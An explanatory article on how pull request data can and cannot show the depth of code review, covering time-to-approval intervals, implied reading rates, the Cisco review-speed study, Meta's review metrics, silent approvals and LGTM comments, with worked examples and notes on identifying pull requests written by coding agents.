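# Measuring review depth and detecting rubber-stamp approvals in pull request data

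## What a pull request records about its review

A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes to merge into a shared codebase, along with the discussion and review of those changes. Most teams expect a second person to examine the changes before the merge, a step called code review. Hosting platforms such as GitHub record the accounts involved, their comments and approvals, and the time of each action. Researchers and engineering managers use these records to estimate how closely a reviewer examined a change and to identify approvals given with little or no examination.

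Rubber-stamp approvals are older than AI, but coding agents (AI systems that write code and open their own pull requests) have made them a more pressing problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed blog posts and Reddit threads by practitioners, who often said that agents now produce code faster than people can review it. If so, reviewers are also more tempted to approve code without reading it.

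### One pull request from opening to merge

Suppose that Mara changes 600 lines of a billing system and wants her colleague Tomas to look at them. The 600 lines form a diff, a listing of what the change adds and deletes. They sit in one or more commits, which are saved revisions with unique identifiers. On GitHub, the source of nearly all the public data on this subject, their day might go like this:

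| Time | What happens | What GitHub stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | Mara opens the pull request | Her account, `created_at`, the commits, the counts of added and deleted lines |
| 09:05 | She asks Tomas for a review | A `review_requested` event with both accounts and a time |
| 13:40 | Tomas reads the diff for half an hour | Nothing public |
| 14:10 | He asks for changes, with a short summary and two comments on specific lines | A review: `user`, `state` (CHANGES_REQUESTED), `body`, `submitted_at`, `commit_id`. For each comment: the file path, the surrounding code and `created_at` |
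| 14:30 | They settle one of his points on a call | Nothing |
| 15:30 | Mara pushes a commit that rewrites 30 of the lines | A new revision with its own identifier |
| 16:02 | Tomas approves | A second review: `state` (APPROVED), an empty `body`, `submitted_at`, and the `commit_id` of the new revision |
| 16:05 | Mara merges | `merged_at`, and an event with her account |

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* documents the review fields, which programs can download through the API. GitHub records review requests and merges in a separate timeline, where each entry has an actor, an event type and a time, according to its *Issue event types*.

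Tomas reviewed the change reasonably well, but the pull request records only part of his work. His approval at 16:02 has no text and no comments on the code. An analyst who looked at that review alone would take it for a formality, while one who looked at the whole pull request would find the earlier objections and the fix. Neither would find the half hour he spent reading, because `submitted_at` marks the end of a review and no field marks when it began. An analyst can only compute intervals around that half hour, such as the seven hours from opening to approval or the 32 minutes from the last push to approval.

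The `commit_id` is also weaker evidence than it looks. When a program submits a review without naming a commit, GitHub fills in the most recent one. The field therefore identifies the revision the verdict applies to, but it doesn't show whether Tomas reread all 600 lines at 16:02, only the 30 new ones, or none of them.

### Review states, comments and required approvals

Each submitted review carries one of three decisions. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines "Comment" as general feedback without a verdict, "Approve" as a signal that the changes are ready to merge, and "Request changes" as feedback that the author should address. The data record these as COMMENTED, APPROVED and CHANGES_REQUESTED. The API requires text for a comment or a request for changes but not for an approval, so an approval without text takes the least effort to submit.

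A review becomes DISMISSED after it is submitted, either because someone with the right permissions cancels it or because the repository is set to cancel approvals automatically when new commits change the diff. GitHub then overwrites the state on the existing record but keeps the original submission time. If Mara had pushed another change at 16:04 in a repository with that setting, Tomas's APPROVED would have become DISMISSED. An analyst who downloaded the data a month later and counted the rows marked APPROVED would miss his approval unless they also checked the timeline, which records dismissals as separate events. Reviewers can also edit the text of a review after submitting it, but nobody can delete a submitted review.

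Written remarks are stored in several places. An inline comment is attached to particular lines of the diff, and a top-level comment belongs to the conversation as a whole. Each review also has its own body, like the summary that Tomas wrote at 14:10. GitHub also treats every pull request as an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks), and programs fetch top-level comments through the part of the interface that serves issues, so a study that queries only the review endpoints will miss them. Inline comments are probably better evidence that somebody looked at the code, since writing one means picking a line. Top-level comments range from design arguments to "thanks!" and commands to bots. Bots also write many comments, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that these inflate apparent review effort unless analysts separate them. GitHub marks each account as a user or a bot, which helps,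 but comments from an agent that works through a person's account appear to come from that person.

Many repositories require approval before merging. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges into an important branch. Only approvals from people with write permission count towards that number, and administrators can also require one from the designated owner of the affected code. By default, administrators can bypass these rules. One optional setting cancels stale approvals, as in Mara's case, and another requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who pushed it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, explains that without these settings a developer can get approval for one version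 of the code and merge another.

When a project requires an approval before merging, people have to supply one to get anything merged, so an approval is weak evidence that the reviewer paid attention. A missing approval is also weak evidence of neglect if the project doesn't require one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, also looked at human pull requests in the same repositories. An account other than the author's had reviewed or commented on 95% of the human pull requests, but had approved only 53%. The repository of Airbyte, a data-integration company, is an extreme case. Other people approved only 17 of its 162 human pull requests, yet the project merged 152. Authors merged 136 of the 145 unapproved pull requests themselves. An analyst who equated approval with review would conclude that hardly anyone at Airbyte looks at anyone else's code,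 which the data do not establish.

### Review depth and the purposes of review

Pull request data has no field for review depth, which is how closely a reviewer examined a change, and an analyst cannot read it directly from the fields that exist. GitHub publishes no log of who opened a diff or how long they spent on it. If a reviewer downloads the branch and runs it, or discusses it with the author in person, the pull request does not show it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which compares how people review agent and human pull requests, cautions that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment, so a missing review in its counts does not imply missing oversight. Agarwal and colleagues add that comment volumes and participant lists may not reflect how difficult the change was.

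Anyone who wants to measure depth therefore has to use a proxy, a recorded quantity such as a comment count that stands in for something unrecorded, such as attention. Detecting a rubber-stamp approval also requires a proxy. Researchers catalogue this bad habit as one of several "review smells", and it means approving a change with little or no examination. The platform doesn't record how closely the reviewer examined the change, only what they submitted. If Tomas had approved Mara's 600 lines without comment ten seconds after she opened the pull request, that would be strong circumstantial evidence of a rubber stamp, but he might have already examined the code while sitting next to her as she wrote it.

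The purpose of the review also matters. The obvious one is finding defects, but Agarwal and colleagues, summarising earlier research, add knowledge transfer, the onboarding of new colleagues, team awareness and governance. Governance here means control by a second person, so that no developer, careless or malicious, can put code into the product alone.

A measure can suit one of these purposes and fail another. For control, an auditor mainly needs to know that a second account approved the revision that Mara merged, and the fields `user`, `state` and `commit_id` nearly establish that without any comments. This shows only formal control, since a second person who approves everything unread exercises none in practice. For sharing knowledge, silent reading may be enough, but a comment count will miss it. Finding defects is harder to capture with either measure. A reviewer can leave twenty comments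 about variable names and miss an error that charges customers twice, while a more careful colleague leaves a single comment pointing out that error.

### How researchers identify agent-authored pull requests

Researchers who study agent-written code also need to know whether an agent wrote the change, which GitHub does not reliably report. In practice, they call a pull request agent-authored when they can attribute it to a coding agent through its account, branch name, label or commit metadata. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) lists such signals for five agents. For GitHub's Copilot agent, they include a branch name that starts with `copilot/`, an agent account as author or assignee, and commits by `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`.

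Agarwal and colleagues use similar rules, based on the branch name, the author's login and the metadata of the first commit. They put accounts that GitHub marks as bots but that match no known agent into a "bot" group. They label everything else "human" by default, so in such a dataset the label means that the rules found no agent signature.

The labels therefore undercount agent use. A developer can run an agent in a terminal and push the result under their own name, and no rule of this kind will catch it. Amplifying's *Languages*, a page from a private tracker of agent activity, excludes Gemini CLI and other terminal agents from its figures for this reason. Even without them, it reports signs of an agent on 30.1% of pull requests across 32 programming languages.

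Unlabelled agent work ends up in the human comparison group. If reviewers treat it the way they treat labelled agent work, this makes the two groups look more alike than they are. That assumption is doubtful, because a developer who pushes agent code under their own name may have read it first, and colleagues who don't know where it came from may review it as that developer's own. The size of the resulting bias is unknown, and arguably so is its direction.

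Swarmia, an engineering metrics vendor, attributes an AI tool's pull request to the person who initiated it, according to its help page *AI tool detection and filters*. Suppose Mara asks Copilot for a change and then approves it. GitHub's raw data lists separate accounts as author and approver, while Swarmia lists Mara as both. Her approval counts as independent review only if someone else is considered responsible for the change.

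### AIDev and Agents in the Wild

Much of the research on agent-authored pull requests draws on two public datasets. One of them, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025. It covers five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. For most of the pull requests, it has only basic metadata. It includes reviews, comments and timelines for a curated subset of 33,596, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). AIDev findings about review therefore rest on under 4% of its pull requests.

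The subset keeps 28,875 review verdicts, 19,450 inline comments and 39,122 top-level comments in separate tables, and an analyst's results depend heavily on which table they start from. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) traced the inline comments to 3,177 pull requests, which leaves more than nine in ten without any. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) also started from the inline comments and classed 4.1% of 3,109 pull requests as approved. That figure is not an approval rate, because the paper took each state from the review to which a comment belonged and so could not count an approval without inline comments, like the one Tomas gave at 16:02.

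*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which presented an earlier and smaller release of AIDev, drew the dataset's human comparison group of 6,628 pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) notes that this doesn't match the later agent subset, which starts at 100 stars. Comparing the two groups without accounting for this difference partly means comparing very popular projects with moderately popular ones.

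Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild* has tracked all public GitHub pull requests, including those by people, since 15 May 2025. One snapshot lists 20.9 million pull requests by humans, 2.08 million by Codex and 17,009 by Claude Code. The more than hundredfold gap between Codex and Claude Code probably reflects how each tool signs its work at least as much as how many people use it. According to the tracker's notes, Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved the work, while Copilot opens a draft without prior approval. Some of the human review of Codex's work may therefore happen before the pull request's first timestamp.

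Agarwal and colleagues built their own sample on this corpus. They kept repositories with at least ten stars that had both agent and human pull requests between May and November 2025, selected 3,000 of the 16,317 that qualified, and retrieved 2,860. They then downloaded the full history of those repositories from January 2020 to February 2026, which includes more than 2.5 million pull requests. The sample runs half a year past AIDev's cutoff and lets them compare agents and people within the same projects. Every project in the sample used agents, so it provides no baseline for how review would have changed without them.

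## Time to approval and the size of the change

Every pull request has timestamps and line counts, so most attempts to estimate review depth start with them. The reasoning is that nobody can read 600 lines closely in a few minutes. An analyst has to choose when to start and stop timing the review, and both choices strongly affect the result.

### Which interval to measure

Time to approval is the time from a stated starting event to an approval. The clock can start when the author opens the pull request, when they mark a draft as ready for review, when a reviewer first does something visible (often called pickup), or when the author pushes the last commit. It can stop at the first approval or the final one. Mara's 600-line change from the previous section has only one approval, at 16:02, and still gives very different results:

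| Interval | Length | Lines per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening to approval | 7 h 2 min | 85 |
| Time waiting on Tomas (opening to his first review, then last push to approval) | 5 h 42 min | 105 |
| First pickup (his 14:10 review) to approval | 1 h 52 min | 321 |
| Last push to approval | 32 min | 1,125 |

None of these rates matches the 1,200 lines an hour of Tomas's unrecorded half-hour reading.

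Published definitions of time to approval vary. Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, list more than half a dozen, including "review interval", "review window" and "pull request latency". One GitHub metric, "time to merge", starts at the first commit on the branch, so it includes time the author spent writing the code. Their own "time-to-accept" runs from publication to acceptance by someone other than the author. LinearB, a vendor of engineering metrics, measures from pickup to the first approval. If the approval is itself the first recorded activity, the result is zero minutes. Silverstone, in LinearB's help page *Time to Approve Metric*, warns that a zero doesn't necessarily mean nobody reviewed the change. The metric therefore can't distinguish a reviewer who read for hours without commenting from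 one who clicked "Approve" at once.

If the author opens a pull request as a draft and keeps working on it, the time from opening to approval includes hours when there was nothing finished to review. GitHub's Copilot agent works this way, so the time from when the draft became ready to approval is a better measure for its pull requests.

The choice between first and final approval matters because authors often change code after a reviewer has accepted it. Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues studied four open-source projects on Phabricator, a review tool that Meta also uses, and found that someone updated the code after acceptance in 16% to 46% of reviews, depending on the project. The first approval may be for a version that nobody merged, and a final approval soon after the last push may cover only a small fix. Mara rewrote 30 lines in the last push, and approving them in 32 minutes works out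 to an unremarkable 56 lines an hour. An analyst who starts the clock at the last push should count only the lines in that push, at least when the same reviewer has already examined the rest.

### The implied reading rate

The implied reading rate is the number of changed lines divided by the time to approval, in lines per hour. If a reviewer approves a 600-line change six minutes after its author opens it, the implied rate is 6,000 lines an hour, which is much too fast for careful reading. If the same reviewer approves it after 17 hours, the implied rate is about 35 lines an hour, which looks thorough. But the reviewer may have spent those hours asleep, in meetings and on their own work, and then looked at the change for two minutes, which is a rate of 18,000 lines an hour.

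Any reading since the pull request opened can take no longer than the time to approval. If *L* is the number of lines, *T* the elapsed time and *r* the unknown reading time, then *r* ≤ *T*, so the implied rate *L*/*T* is a lower limit on the true reading speed *L*/*r*. Six minutes is too short for a careful first reading of 600 lines, but an approval after 17 hours is compatible with a careful reading, a skim or no reading at all.

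In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied whether hasty review is associated with later defects. They called a change "hastily reviewed" if a reviewer approved it at more than 200 lines an hour, measured from the creation of the review request. Because reviewers may start late and then rush, they treated their count of hasty reviews as a lower bound.

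A fixed rate also sets different minimum times for small and large changes. At 200 lines an hour, a 5,000-line change has to stay open for 25 hours to avoid the flag, and a ten-line change for three minutes. A reviewer who takes four minutes to notice the request can approve the ten lines unread without being flagged.

McIntosh and colleagues also wrote that the reviews their rule flags are "certainly rushed". That goes too far, because even a very short interval can have an innocent explanation:

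- The reviewer had already read the code, perhaps in an earlier draft or in a pull request that the author closed and reopened.
- The author and the reviewer wrote the code together.
- A tool generated most of the lines, or the author only moved them from one file to another.
- The reviewer had approved the same diff before, and the repository cancelled that approval when the author updated the branch.
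- Several reviewers divided the files among themselves, so none of them had to read the whole change.

The largest changes are the most likely to have an extreme implied rate, and they often contain generated or moved code. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) hand-classified a random sample of 100 unusually large pull requests from popular GitHub projects. Of these, 31 were new code. Another 55 were major refactorings (mostly moves and renames), backports of existing code to older versions, dependency updates, merges between branches, or removals of dead code. Few reviewers would read those 55 line by line, and arguably they shouldn't. Kudrjavets et al. also note that GitHub counts an edited line twice, as one deletion and one addition, so a 300-line edit appears as 600 changed lines.

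An analyst can account for some legitimate quick approvals by excluding generated files and repeat approvals of an unchanged diff. Pair programming and earlier reading usually leave no record in the data, so the approvals that follow them can't be filtered out. A very short time to approval is therefore good evidence of a rubber stamp only when the change is large, hand-written and new to the reviewer, and an analyst can reliably determine only its size from the data.

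### The limits of 400 lines and 500 lines an hour

The review limits engineers quote most often, 200 to 400 lines at a time and roughly 500 lines an hour, come from a 2006 study at Cisco Systems. SmartBear, which sells a review tool called Code Collaborator, ran the study with the Cisco group that developed MeetingPlace, a conferencing product. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change before it entered version control, for a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. The tool recorded the lines, person-hours and defects.

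SmartBear summarised the results in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published on AgileConnection. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review exceeded 200 lines, so the article recommends 200 lines and sets 400 as the absolute maximum. It gives 400 to 500 lines an hour as the fastest acceptable speed, and suggests that above 1,000 the reviewer probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all". Tomas reviewed faster than that, but his comments led to a fix.

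The article leaves out the statistical methods and refers readers to SmartBear's own book. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a developer's critical reading of the relevant chapter, describes some of the study's design. SmartBear didn't fully trust the defects logged in the tool, so it drew 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. A defect was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so giving a variable a better name presumably counted. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% of the reviews found none.

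One of the study's main results is weaker than it looks because 61% of the sampled reviews found no defects. Reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average defect density in 87% of cases. But a review that finds nothing is always below average, so at least 61% of all the sampled reviews, fast and slow together, were below average too. The fast reviews still did worse, but by a much smaller margin than the 87% suggests.

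The study also found that reviewers detected defects at a fairly steady rate, around 15 an hour. Since defects per line equal defects per hour divided by lines per hour, a reviewer working at that rate finds 100 defects per thousand lines when covering 150 lines an hour, 30 when covering 500, and 15 when covering 1,000. The decline is smooth, with no threshold at 400 or 500 lines an hour. This decline fits the common-sense view that more time on the same code turns up more problems. It would also fit if causation ran the other way, since a reviewer who finds a problem has to stop and write it up, which lowers their speed.

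Defect density has a similar weakness when an analyst compares reviews of different sizes. A single defect in a ten-line change gives a density of 100 per thousand lines, and a reviewer of 1,000 lines would have to find 100 defects to match it. Very high densities will therefore cluster among small changes, however well people review the large ones. Nobody assigned sizes or speeds at random, either, so small changes may have been different kinds of work. SmartBear also had an interest in the outcome, since it presents the study on a customer page next to a Cisco team's endorsement of the tool.

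The older inspection literature gives slower limits. Michael Fagan's rules for formal inspections, in which a small team goes through code in meetings, recommend about 125 lines an hour and at most 250. McIntosh and colleagues took their figure of 200 lines an hour from Kemerer and Paulk (2009). *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* related review rate to defect removal in two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. It controlled for several confounding factors, so it is better evidence than the Cisco study that speed matters. But because the programs came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work, it is weaker evidence about how fast a colleague can check a change to a large codebase they already know.

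The numbers have nevertheless become general rules. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* turned the Cisco results into a cap of 400 lines per pull request, but says the right number depends on the team and the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) still gives 200 lines an hour as best practice. Teams now set size limits for agents too. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent at Bloomberg that opens small maintenance pull requests. After reviewing 39 of them, the first team to adopt it set a 100-line limit, which an automatic check enforces. The paper acknowledges that size is a limited metric and calls for better proxies for review effort.

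Analysts who apply these limits to pull request data are also comparing different measures of time. The Cisco rates use the time that the review tool attributed to reviewing, whereas an implied reading rate on GitHub uses elapsed time. An approval that exceeds 500 lines an hour on elapsed time also exceeds it on reading time, unless one of the innocent explanations applies. A rate below the limit isn't evidence of a careful review, because elapsed time can include time not spent reading.

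### How elapsed time varies with size

Larger pull requests take only slightly longer to merge, which suggests that reading doesn't take up much of the elapsed time. For *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets and colleagues collected 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects, ten for each of ten programming languages. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between size and time to merge, which is 1 if larger changes always take longer and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.26 overall and ranged from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python. The paper concludes that there is no relationship, but it would be more accurate to call the relationship weak.

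The researchers used time to merge because few of the GitHub projects recorded approvals consistently. They checked the result against 401,790 reviews on Phabricator and Gerrit, which both record acceptance. In those reviews, the correlation between size and time to acceptance was between 0.11 and 0.32. The researchers also excluded about 16,000 pull requests with no measurable time to merge from the GitHub analysis, because they wanted cases with meaningful review. That makes sense for a study of delays, but it removes some of the cases that matter most for detecting rubber stamps.

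Research on agent-authored pull requests has similar findings. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) used information available at submission to predict the number of review comments and the time to merge. Its predictions of time were worse, which it attributes to queues, automated tests, reviewer availability and release schedules. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) measured effort by comments and reviews rather than time to merge, because they correlate more strongly with size. It also found that agents' pull requests split into instant merges and long, often unsuccessful iterations. An average time to merge may therefore describe very few of them.

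Much of the delay before a merge can come after approval. For the waiting-time study, Kudrjavets and colleagues divided 350,043 reviews on Gerrit and Phabricator into stages. In FreeBSD, an operating system project on Phabricator, the median time to acceptance was 9.6 hours and the median time to merge was 58 hours. Across the four Phabricator projects, the median share of a review's lifetime that came after acceptance ranged from 29% to 63%. On Gerrit, which by default merges accepted changes automatically, it was 1% or less. GitHub, like Phabricator, normally leaves the merge to a person, so time to merge is a poor substitute for time to approval there.

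The wait for a first response is just as hard to interpret. The researchers read 100 reviews in which the first response took more than eight hours. Reviewers explained the delay in only 2% of them, usually by saying they had been busy. A review that started late may still have been quick once it began.

One result in the same study does hint at shallow review of large changes. The share of reviews whose first response was an acceptance fell as changes got larger, then rose again above about 180 lines. The researchers suspect that people look at very large changes less carefully and accept them about as readily as small ones, but they call for further research. The mix of changes could also explain the rise. If many of the largest ones consist of moved or backported code, a reviewer can reasonably accept them at once.

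### Why time per line falls with size

The weak link between size and time creates a trap for anyone who divides one by the other. Take three pull requests at the median, 75th and 90th percentiles of size in the GitHub data, and suppose that reviewers approve each of them after 17 hours:

| Changed lines | Elapsed minutes per line | Implied lines per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 46 | 1.3 |
| 101 | 10 | 5.9 |
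| 381 | 2.7 | 22 |

All three changes took the same time, so a chart of time per line against size would fall steeply only because a constant is divided by a growing number. The curve alone doesn't show that reviewers skim large changes, since random data with no link between size and time would produce the same curve.

Pull request size and time to merge are weakly related, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of the relationship. In the GitHub data, the 75th percentile is about 4.6 times the median for both, so they have a similar spread on a logarithmic scale. If both are roughly bell-shaped on that scale, a rank correlation of 0.26 means that time to merge grows roughly as size to the power of 0.27. Doubling the size of a pull request would then increase its time to merge by about 20% and its lines per hour by about 66%.

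Differences in the size of changes can distort comparisons between agents and people when the implied reading rate is calculated as lines changed divided by time to approval. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, the median pull request changed 66 lines if it had an AI label and 41 if it did not. If reviewers took equally long to approve both, the implied reading rate would be 61% higher for the AI-labelled one. Trends over time have the same problem. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change landed by a person at Meta grew by 105.9% in significant lines in a year. The implied reading rate would probably have risen sharply over that year even if everyone had read exactly as before and spent longer on larger changes.

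Analysts can avoid most of this distortion by comparing approvals only within narrow size bands. They can also shuffle the approval times at random among the pull requests and redraw the chart. Shuffling removes any real link between size and time, so whatever slope remains comes from the division itself.

A longer wait does not mean a deeper review either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that total time from start to finish increased at the company it studied as the volume of pull requests outgrew review capacity. During the study, the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Using elapsed time to measure care would therefore have wrongly shown an improvement.

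### Time In Review and Eyeball Time at Meta

Meta runs its own review tool and measures the time a change waits for review separately from the time reviewers spend looking at it. A Meta engineering blog post defines Time In Review as the total time a diff (Meta's name for a pull request) spends waiting on reviewers, added up over all rounds. Mara's pull request would have a Time In Review of 5 hours and 42 minutes, which excludes the 80 minutes between Tomas's objections and her fix. In early 2021 the median was a few hours, but the slowest quarter took up to a day longer. Engineers were less satisfied the longer their slowest reviews took, so Meta set out to shorten the slowest reviews.

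The easiest way to shorten review times would be to approve diffs without reading them, so Meta added a guardrail, a second measure that an experiment must not make worse. It chose Eyeball Time, the total time reviewers spend looking at a diff, on the assumption that more rubber-stamping would lower it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes the equivalent measure in its experiments, TimeSpent, as time on the diff's review page.

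Outsiders can't use pull request data to compute how long a reviewer spends on a diff, because that requires telemetry about what employees have open on their screens. A company that controls its review tool can collect this telemetry fairly easily. According to Rigby and colleagues, SmartBear's tool has collected it since 2006, partly to identify reviewers who spend too little time on a diff for its size. The data are sensitive, and Meta's experiment system gives researchers averages and deletes identifiable data after 90 days.

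Rigby and colleagues ran three randomised experiments on how Meta suggests reviewers. The first, on 82,000 diffs, tested a more accurate recommender and found no significant change in either waiting or viewing time. The second, on 28,000 authors, tried to spread the work more evenly and also left both times about the same. The third covered diffs assigned only to a team, where everyone could assume that someone else would respond. For half of 12,500 authors, the system also named one person, chosen at random from its top three suggestions. Time In Review fell by 11.6%, with no significant drop in viewing time.

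The third experiment is the best direct evidence that elapsed time and reading time can change independently. Reviews finished sooner because people started sooner, and on GitHub this would have raised the implied reading rate even though nobody seems to have read faster. The evidence on rubber-stamping is less conclusive. Rigby and colleagues infer that reviewers were not rubber-stamping because the first experiment found no significant change, but that result shows only that they detected no increase in rubber-stamping. An average can also stay level while some reviewers rush and others take longer. Time on a page isn't quite reading time either, since a reviewer can leave the page open during lunch or read the code in their own editor.

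Still, the guardrail is clearly better than measuring speed alone. *Nudge* (2020), a Microsoft paper on reminders for overdue pull requests, focused on calendar time because it was easy to observe. It assumed that reminders would not affect review quality and left the possibility of rushed reviews to future research. Meta later built a similar reminder bot, which cut average Time In Review by 7% and the share of diffs that waited more than three days by 12%. Its blog post gives no Eyeball Time result for the bot, although reminders can easily make reviewers hurry.

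Automated approval complicates both measures. Adams and colleagues describe a system at Meta that reviews low-risk diffs, many of them written by AI, and can land some without human review. The system has handled more than 535,000 diffs, and the median time they spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for diffs that people reviewed. If an analyst pools the two groups, waiting and viewing times can both fall even though human reviewers haven't changed how they work.

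## Silent approvals and comment density

An inline comment suggests that somebody looked at the code, so analysts often treat a lack of comments as a warning sign and count the approvals and pull requests that have none. The usual unit is the silent approval, an approval by someone other than the pull request's author with no written text or inline comments. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) instead uses "silent" for agent-written pull requests with no comments or discussion at all.

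### Calculating the rates

Three measures cover most of the published figures:

- Silent approval rate = silent approvals ÷ all approvals by people other than the author
- Comment-free pull request rate = pull requests without review comments ÷ all pull requests in the sample
- Comment density = 1,000 × review comments ÷ changed lines

Suppose that Mara's team merges five pull requests in a week, including her 600-line billing change:

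| Pull request | Changed lines | What reviewers submitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (Mara's) | 600 | A request for changes with a summary and two inline comments, then a silent approval |
| B | 40 | Two silent approvals |
| C | 10 | One approval with the text "LGTM" |
| D | 250 | One approval with three inline comments |
| E | 100 | Nothing |

These records yield quite different rates:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
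| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent approvals, out of all approvals | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Pull requests with at least one silent approval | 2 of 5 (A, B) | 40% |
| Pull requests without any written feedback | 2 of 5 (B, E) | 40% |
| The same, among reviewed pull requests only | 1 of 4 (B) | 25% |
| Pull requests without inline comments | 3 of 5 (B, C, E) | 60% |

Pull request B counts twice in the silent approval rate and once in the others. A team that requires two approvals will probably have a higher silent approval rate than a team that requires one, because a colleague has often already made the second reviewer's point. Pull request A has a silent approval but is not comment-free, since Tomas raised his objections in an earlier review. GitHub also stores inline comments separately if a reviewer posts them one at a time, so a reviewer who posts five and then clicks "Approve" has still given a silent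 approval.

Appfire's analytics reports count a GitHub approval as a comment, according to the company's *API guide*. Under that rule, only pull request E has no comments, and the rate drops to 20%.

Comment density depends on how the analyst averages it. The team received five inline comments on 1,000 changed lines, or 5 per 1,000 lines. When density is calculated separately for each of the five pull requests, the average is 3.1 and the median is zero. The analyst must also decide whether to count top-level comments, and should exclude bot comments and the author's own replies, which GitHub stores alongside the reviewer's comments. Like time per line, density tends to fall as changes get larger, regardless of how people review them.

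### "LGTM" and Graphite's figures

The comment "LGTM", short for "looks good to me", gave pull request C's author no more information than an empty approval would have. Many analysts therefore treat the two alike. They convert the comment to lowercase and remove punctuation, then compare it with a list of stock phrases or count its words. In the example, counting "LGTM" as silent raises the silent approval rate from 60% to 80%.

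A three-word limit counts "LGTM" as minimal feedback but not "looks good to me". It also counts "Race condition?", which could be a valuable comment. A list of phrases avoids that error but can penalise reviewers for following instructions. *Review pull requests*, the guide for reviewers of ESLint, a widely used JavaScript code checker, asks them to check conventions, tests and documentation, among other things, and to write "LGTM" if they find no outstanding issues. Reviewers who want a second opinion should write "LGTM but would like someone else to verify", which a search for "LGTM" would classify as a rubber stamp.

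The best-known figures that count reviews with very short text come from Graphite, which sells a code review tool. Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* covers pull requests that active committers had merged since January 2023. Reviewers approved 46% of them without any top-level or inline comments. In another 19%, all the reviews together contained fewer than three words, most often a variation of "LGTM", a thumbs-up or "thank you". These two groups add up to the 65% in the title. Graphite gives the cut-off as both "fewer than 3 words" and "0-3 words". In 8.4% of merged pull requests, several people approved and none commented.

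In Graphite's breakdown, another 16% of merged pull requests were like Mara's, with a silent approval as well as comments or a request for changes. Graphite suggests that the reviewer may have approved once the author had dealt with the comments. Counting every pull request with at least one silent approval would give 62% instead of 46%.

The 46% may be too high, though. The main categories (46% without comments, 36% approved directly with some text, and the 16%) add up to 98%, which leaves too little for the unreviewed pull requests in Graphite's *13% of PRs are merged without review*, which also covers active committers since 2023. Either the breakdown covers only reviewed pull requests, or the 46% includes some that nobody reviewed. Graphite's note on method suggests the second, since it describes filtering for pull requests "without any reviews, comments, or change requests". If the 46%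 includes all of the unreviewed 13%, only about 33% of merged pull requests had a silent approval and nothing else. On either reading, between a quarter and a third of the pull requests with a silent approval also had other recorded feedback.

### Are comment-free reviews superficial?

In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) tested whether reviews without comments are more often superficial. In a subset of pull requests from five large software projects, 64.7% had comment-free reviews. The researchers then examined reviews by hand for the "LGTM smell", their term for a superficial review, and found it 3.5 times as often in comment-free reviews as in commented ones.

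A ratio of 3.5 supports using silence as a warning sign, but it doesn't determine how many silent reviews are superficial. If 5% of commented reviews are superficial, then 17.5% of silent ones are, and an analyst who flags every silent review will be wrong more than four times out of five. If 20% of commented reviews are superficial, then 70% of silent ones are, and most of the flags will be right. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, cite an LGTM rate of 18% from this study and an earlier one. If that rate applied to these five projects, about 24% of the silent reviews and 7% of the commented ones would be superficial.

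The ratio is more useful for estimating how many superficial reviews a search for comment-free reviews would miss. If 64.7% of reviews have no comments and the ratio is 3.5, about 87% of superficial reviews would have no comments, whatever the overall rate of superficial reviews. The search would therefore catch most of them, along with a possibly much larger number of adequate reviews. Both calculations assume that the reviews examined by hand were typical. The 3.5 may also be somewhat inflated, because anyone judging a review from its public record can see that it has no comments, and this could influence the verdict.

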